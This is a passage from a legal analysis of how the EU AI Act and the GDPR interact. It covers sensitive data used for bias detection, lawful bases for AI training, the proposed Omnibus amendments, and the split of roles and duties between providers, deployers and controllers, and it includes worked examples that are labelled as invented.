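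Van Bekkum calls the rule an exception, though he accepts that strictly speaking it implements one that the GDPR already contains. Article 9(2)(g) allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest on the basis of EU or national law. That law must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain specific safeguards. A provider cannot rely on Article 9(2)(g) without such a law, and Article 10(5) supplied one.

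The recitals support him. Recital 70 of the AI Act places bias detection under the public-interest ground in Article 9(2)(g) GDPR, and recital 9 of the AI Omnibus calls the rule a "legal basis" whose safeguards ensure compliance with that provision. The amended Article 2(7) says that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, but this is "without prejudice to" Article 4a, a qualification that would make little sense if Article 4a changed nothing. The demand for a further Article 9 ground is therefore hard to defend. A court could still ask whether it is proportionate to extend the rule to every AI system, however trivial.

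Every use of personal data also needs a lawful basis under Article 6 GDPR. Van Bekkum thinks the best candidate is compliance with a legal obligation, since Article 10 of the AI Act obliges providers to look for bias. The alternative is legitimate interests, but then people can object to the use of their data, and if enough of them do, the sample may no longer be representative.

His preferred answer does not work for the companies that the AI Omnibus added, because the second paragraph of Article 4a expressly creates no obligation. The private companies among them will probably have to rely on legitimate interests. Even providers of high-risk systems will find it awkward to cite a duty that does not apply until December 2027 or later.

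### Sensitive data left in training sets

Article 4a is for companies that use sensitive data on purpose and does not help a developer who finds information about people's illnesses and religious beliefs in text collected from the web. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the GDPR Omnibus proposal, would address that situation by adding Article 9(2)(k) to the GDPR for developing and operating AI. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting special-category data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from other parties.

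In *Leaked GDPR reform*, which discusses an earlier leaked draft, Barczentewicz argues that developers could exclude all sensitive data only by checking their sources by hand, and that a legal duty to exclude it would amount to a ban on LLMs. This is convincing for models trained on much of the web, but less so for a bank that trains a system on its own customer records and knows what each column contains.

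The new ground would not replace Article 4a, since a company can hardly claim to be avoiding data on ethnic origin while asking people for it. The two could work against each other, because a developer that removes all information about ethnic origin from its training data may have to collect it again to test for bias. The wording may still change. Barczentewicz (2026) reports in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse* that Ireland reopened the Council's negotiations on the proposal when it took over the presidency in July.

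### Anonymised and synthetic data

Under condition (a), a company may use real sensitive data only if anonymised or synthetic data would not work, so the scope of Article 4a depends partly on what counts as anonymous. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Van Bekkum notes that whether they fall outside the GDPR depends on whether anyone can link them to a person, although the AI Act mentions them alongside anonymised data as if they always did. Creating them also requires real sensitive data, so a company may have to rely on Article 4a to produce the synthetic data it then uses instead.

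Suppose a statistics office adds ethnic origin to a bank's list of loan applicants, replaces the names with codes and gives the file to an outside auditor. The file would be personal data for the bank, which could match incomes and postcodes with its own records, but it might be anonymous for the auditor under *EDPS v SRB*. If so, the auditor could test for bias without meeting any of the six conditions, and the bank would struggle to show that it needed its own data on ethnic origin.

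If the file is also personal data for the auditor, the auditor cannot rely on Article 4a, because it is neither a provider nor a deployer. Even if it acts on the bank's behalf, condition (d) may exclude it as another party. A strict definition of anonymity could therefore make independent bias audits very difficult.

A loose definition of personal data is also dangerous, as Stalla-Bourdillon argues about the Commission's proposed definition. A file that links applicants' ethnic origin to their income and postcode needs protecting from anyone who could identify the applicants, even if the auditor cannot.

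### A bank tests its loan decisions

The bank in this example and all its figures are invented. It uses an outside vendor's AI system to decide on 40,000 personal loan applications a year. Credit assessment is on the Annex III list, so the bank is the deployer of a high-risk system. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) warns that such systems can hide bias based on clients' ethnicity or where they live. The bank wants to know whether its approval rates differ by ethnic origin.

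The bank starts with public statistics on ethnic origin by postcode, which are anonymous. Approval rates are lower in districts where many people belong to group B. But the statistics cover all residents, not just loan applicants, so they cannot show whether the system treats applicants from group B worse. If the bank has no other source, such as a statistics office willing to do the matching and return only the approval rates, it probably meets condition (a).

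The bank then asks a random selection of past applicants about their ethnic origin, relying on legitimate interests and Article 4a, until it has 4,000 answers.

| | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3,400 | 2,380 | 70% |
| Group B | 600 | 330 | 55% |

The gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Data on all 40,000 applicants would cut the margin to a little over 1 point without changing the conclusion, so the bank would struggle to justify collecting it as strictly necessary. A regulator might ask why 1,000 answers, with a margin of about 8.5 points, were not enough. The bank can reply that it also needs to compare people with similar finances, and that 1,000 answers would include only about 150 people from group B.

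The bank makes that comparison using the applicants' incomes and debts, which it collected to make the loan decisions. Checking those decisions is probably a compatible purpose. Among applicants with similar finances, the gap is 9 points. This is a good reason to look for a cause, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination, since the bank may be able to justify the difference.

The bank suspects that postcodes are acting as a proxy for ethnic origin, and the vendor supplies a version of the system that doesn't use them. When the bank runs the same 4,000 applications through it, the gap between applicants with similar finances falls to 3 points, which could be chance. Article 4a also covers this second use, because it allows processing to correct bias as well as to detect it.

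Condition (d) prohibits the bank from sending the 4,000 records to the vendor for retraining. The bank can send the approval rates, as long as no group is so small that its rate reveals one person's result. The bank's marketing department also cannot use the answers to choose customers for an advertising campaign, because that would be a new purpose that Article 4a does not cover.

The bank also has to delete the answers once it has corrected the bias. It will need a new sample to check next year whether the gap has come back.

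## Who is accountable: developers, providers and deployers

The bank in the last example had to find a fault in a system that the vendor had built, and the vendor had to fix it without seeing the bank's data. Both laws divide responsibility between such companies. The AI Act does so based on whose name is on a system and who uses it, and the GDPR based on who decides why and how to process personal data.

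The table applies these tests to invented cases. It does not come from Stalla-Bourdillon's work.

| Situation | AI Act role | GDPR role |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor trains a CV-ranking tool on real CVs | Provider | Controller for the training |
| The vendor hosts the tool and ranks candidates on an agency's instructions | Provider | Processor for the agency |
| A vendor trains the tool on invented CVs, and customers run it on their own servers | Provider | None |
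| An agency decides to rank its candidates with the tool | Deployer | Controller |
| A screening company runs the tool for an employer, on the employer's instructions | Probably deployer | Processor |

A vendor can have two GDPR roles for one product. If it also uses the agency's CVs to improve the tool, it becomes a controller for that use because the purpose is its own. The EDPB adds that companies whose decisions are closely linked may be joint controllers.

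A vendor that receives only coded CVs might argue, based on *EDPS v SRB*, that the CVs are not personal data when it holds them. The Council's negotiating position on the GDPR Omnibus proposal would rule out this argument for processors. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that, under this position, anyone who processes data on another's behalf would always remain subject to the GDPR.

In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) find it unclear how controllers and providers should handle requests for access, correction and erasure once a model has absorbed personal data. A candidate will usually write to the agency, because that is the company she knows, but only the vendor can change the model. The vendor trained the model as a controller in its own right, so a processor's duty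 to help its controller answer such requests does not solve the problem.

### Duties under the AI Act

Article 16 lists the duties of a high-risk system's provider. The system must meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider must also run a quality management system, assess the system before it goes on the market, sign an EU declaration of conformity, add the CE marking and register the system where the Act requires it. The provider cannot avoid these duties by paying someone else to write the code. Fabiano (2025) points out in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* that they fall on whoever presents the system to the public as its own.

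Article 26 gives deployers a shorter list of duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and stop using it if it presents a risk. They must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, highlights the duty to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, because logs often contain personal data. A deployer therefore needs a retention period that satisfies both the AI Act and the GDPR.

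Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. If an agency buys a tool that only puts CVs into a standard form and then uses it to rank candidates, the agency becomes the provider, with all the duties in Article 16, even if it has written no code. The vendor is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate and hand over the necessary information unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The agency remains the controller under the GDPR, but it will need to revise its DPIA.

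### The two impact assessments

Article 27 requires a FRIA only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The bank in the last example would need one, but an ordinary private employer that ranks job applicants would not.

But the employer would need a DPIA. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) concludes that a DPIA is necessary for 22 of the 25 high-risk uses it counts in Annex III, and may be necessary for the other three. Many private deployers therefore have to write only one impact assessment themselves, the one the GDPR requires.

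The DPIA and the FRIA overlap a good deal. A DPIA has to cover the risks and safeguards and explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate. A FRIA describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, who might suffer harm, who oversees the system and what happens if something goes wrong. A FRIA also has to consider people whose data the system never processes, such as the children of a rejected loan applicant.

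If a DPIA already covers a point, the FRIA only has to complement it. Pandit and Rintamäki suggest that a deployer can either build the FRIA on an existing DPIA or write both together. The deployer must still notify the market surveillance authority of the FRIA's results, but has to consult the data protection authority about a DPIA only if a high risk remains after safeguards. Graux and colleagues criticise this duplication and recommend that authorities recognise each other's assessments. That would save paperwork, but someone would still have to check the parts that only one assessment covers.

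### A lawful basis for training

Being a provider or a deployer does not give a company a lawful basis for processing personal data. In the title of their 2023 article on ChatGPT, Stalla-Bourdillon and Trigo Kramcsak ask whether training AI calls for "a blended approach". This probably means that a developer may need to combine several lawful bases. That reading is an inference from the title, as are the following reasons why one basis might not be enough.

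A chatbot's developer gets personal data both from account holders who have accepted its terms and from people who wrote something on a website it later scraped. IAPP's *How to train AI lawfully* considers consent practically impossible for scraped data and notes that a contract would cover few of the people concerned. That leaves legitimate interests as a legal basis, which requires the developer to weigh its own interests against theirs. Kuru (2024) argues in a case study of ChatGPT that legitimate interests are not enough if the data reveal someone's health or religion, because Article 9 GDPR also applies.

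According to the law firm Ashurst, an EDPB task force found that OpenAI relied on the same legal basis, legitimate interests, for scraped data and for what users typed in or uploaded.

Stalla-Bourdillon and Trigo Kramcsak include "data protection by design" in the assessment, alongside lawful bases. Article 25 GDPR requires a controller to build in safeguards both when it plans the processing and when it carries it out. A developer therefore probably has to decide what data to leave out before it collects any, because removing data from a trained model is much harder.

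The EDPB has since suggested that a developer could avoid particularly intrusive websites, respect files that websites use to refuse scraping, set time limits on what it collects and let people opt out before collection starts. The developer could also let people report that a model has memorised their data. The EDPB considers that such steps can help a developer pass the balancing test, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

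The 2023 article is an early position, and the law on legitimate interests has become clearer since then. In Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB accepted that they can support training if the developer passes three steps:

1. The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a conversational agent to assist users can qualify.
2. The processing is necessary, and no less intrusive method would work.
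3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the developer's interest.

The third step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, including whether they know that their data are online. Someone who described an illness on a small patients' forum in 2009 could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on the post. The Opinion makes it easier to rely on one basis under Article 6, but it does not remove the problem of special-category data.

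### The proposed Article 88c

The GDPR Omnibus proposal would add an Article 88c confirming that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI. Hordern and Roccia report in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* that the EDPB and the EDPS saw no need for it. If lawmakers keep the article, the two bodies want more clarity on the balancing test and the right to object, and more transparency.

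The Council initially agreed with them. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a draft of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed the new article. But the negotiating position announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) includes a version of the article, now numbered Article 88bis.

noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy campaign group that Max Schrems founded, describes the Council's text as "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any processing for AI automatically lawful. Cornelißen disagrees, because the text relies on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR and the balancing test is part of that provision. This is the better reading of the law. But noyb is right that the safeguards the Council added, such as a reference to the right to object, would apply even without the new article.

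If both points are correct, Article 88bis would change little for a developer that already does a proper balancing test. It might still help in court, where the developer could point out that lawmakers had expressly approved this use of legitimate interests. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the Commission's original version of the article among the package's "genuine gains".

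None of this is law yet. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations have to wait for the Parliament's position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027.

### Using a model that someone trained unlawfully

Opinion 28/2024 also considers what happens if a developer had no lawful basis for training an AI model. It distinguishes three situations and leaves aside other breaches, such as failing to inform people.

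In the first scenario, the model still contains personal data and the same controller goes on to use the model. If an authority orders the controller to delete the data, the controller must stop using them. Otherwise, how the earlier breach affects the later use depends on the case, including whether training and use have separate purposes. If the controller relies on legitimate interests for the use, the breach counts in the balancing test.

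In the second, another controller uses the model. That controller is responsible for its own processing and should assess whether the developer trained the model lawfully. It should consider where the data came from and whether an authority or a court has found an infringement. How thorough the assessment must be depends on the risk to the people whose data trained the model.

In the third case, the developer anonymises the model before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach should not affect its use, though the developer has to prove that the model is anonymous. The breach also does not make it unlawful to process new personal data that users enter.

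In all three situations, authorities can still act against the original training. They can restrict the processing, fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. Velli (2024) notes that erasure can be technically complex for models. National law may also be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian rule that prohibits using unlawfully processed data.

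These rules support Stalla-Bourdillon and Rossi's view that the Opinion leaves room for anonymisation as a remedy and for low-risk uses of state-of-the-art base models, which are general models that other companies build on. The room for low-risk uses probably comes from the sliding scale in the second situation, though this is an inference.

Their main reservation is that the EDPB does not clearly draw conclusions from how developers currently build LLMs, which is by scraping the web on a massive scale without first tagging the data. They do not accuse the EDPB of misrepresenting the issues. Tagging matters for accountability because a developer that has not recorded what its data contain may be unable to find one person's information or tell a customer how much of the data concerned health.

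The charge of vagueness, which Lölfing supports, has some force here, because a company that wants to use someone else's model cannot tell how much checking is enough. The balance that Stalla-Bourdillon and Rossi see in the Opinion has an advantage, since a single fixed standard would have had to be strict enough for the riskiest uses, leaving no room for low-risk ones. But this does little to help a small company without a legal department.

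Another possible objection to the third situation is that a developer who scrapes first and anonymises later keeps a valuable model that it could not have built lawfully. An authority can still fine the developer and examine the anonymisation, but an order to erase the model would be harder to justify as proportionate, since an anonymous model no longer exposes anyone's data. The fine therefore has to be large enough to outweigh what the developer gained. The problem may seldom arise for the largest models, given that Germany's federal authority, quoted by Roccia, doubts whether complete anonymisation is possible. The objection is stronger for smaller models that a developer can fully anonymise.

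### One model, two tools

Suppose a private engineering firm licenses an LLM whose developer trained it on scraped web pages. The firm builds two tools on the LLM for its own use. One answers employees' questions from internal documents, and the other ranks job applicants. The firm is the provider of both tools because it puts them into service under its own name, and their deployer because it uses them.

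| | Search tool | Recruitment filter |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Hardly any duties | High-risk: Articles 16 and 26, from December 2027 |
| GDPR role | Controller for personal data in the documents | Controller for the applications |
| DPIA | Depends on the documents, for example whether they include personnel files | Yes |
| FRIA | No | No, because the firm is a private employer |
| Main practical check | Employees can find only documents that they are allowed to open | A person with real power to overrule the ranking decides on each applicant |

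The firm also has to check the model's origins, and the AI Act's categories are a poor guide to how careful that check should be. The EDPB's sliding scale concerns the people in the training data, not the applicants. The search tool writes free text and might reveal a stranger's phone number, whereas the filter might output only a score. The "low-risk" search tool could therefore need the more careful check, unless the firm restricts its answers to the internal documents. With the filter, the model may have memorised something about an applicant that affects the score.

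The firm can test both tools for leaks and look up published decisions against the developer. Only the developer can provide the following:

- where the training data came from and what it excluded
- its balancing test for the training
- the results of comparing the model's outputs with the training data
- what it does when someone objects or asks for erasure

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act entitles the firm to some of this, including information on the type and origin of the training data. This right does not cover the balancing test or apply to most open-source models. Article 53(1)(c) concerns copyright, although Teichmann describes it as requiring a policy on EU data laws. The firm should therefore write the missing items into its contract before it builds anything.

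The firm has a particular reason to do so for the filter because, as the provider of a high-risk system, it must sign a declaration of conformity that includes a statement of compliance with EU data protection law. The EDPB does not regard such a declaration as conclusive, and the firm would be vouching for a system built on a model whose training it cannot inspect. If an authority later orders the developer to erase the model, the firm may have to replace both tools.
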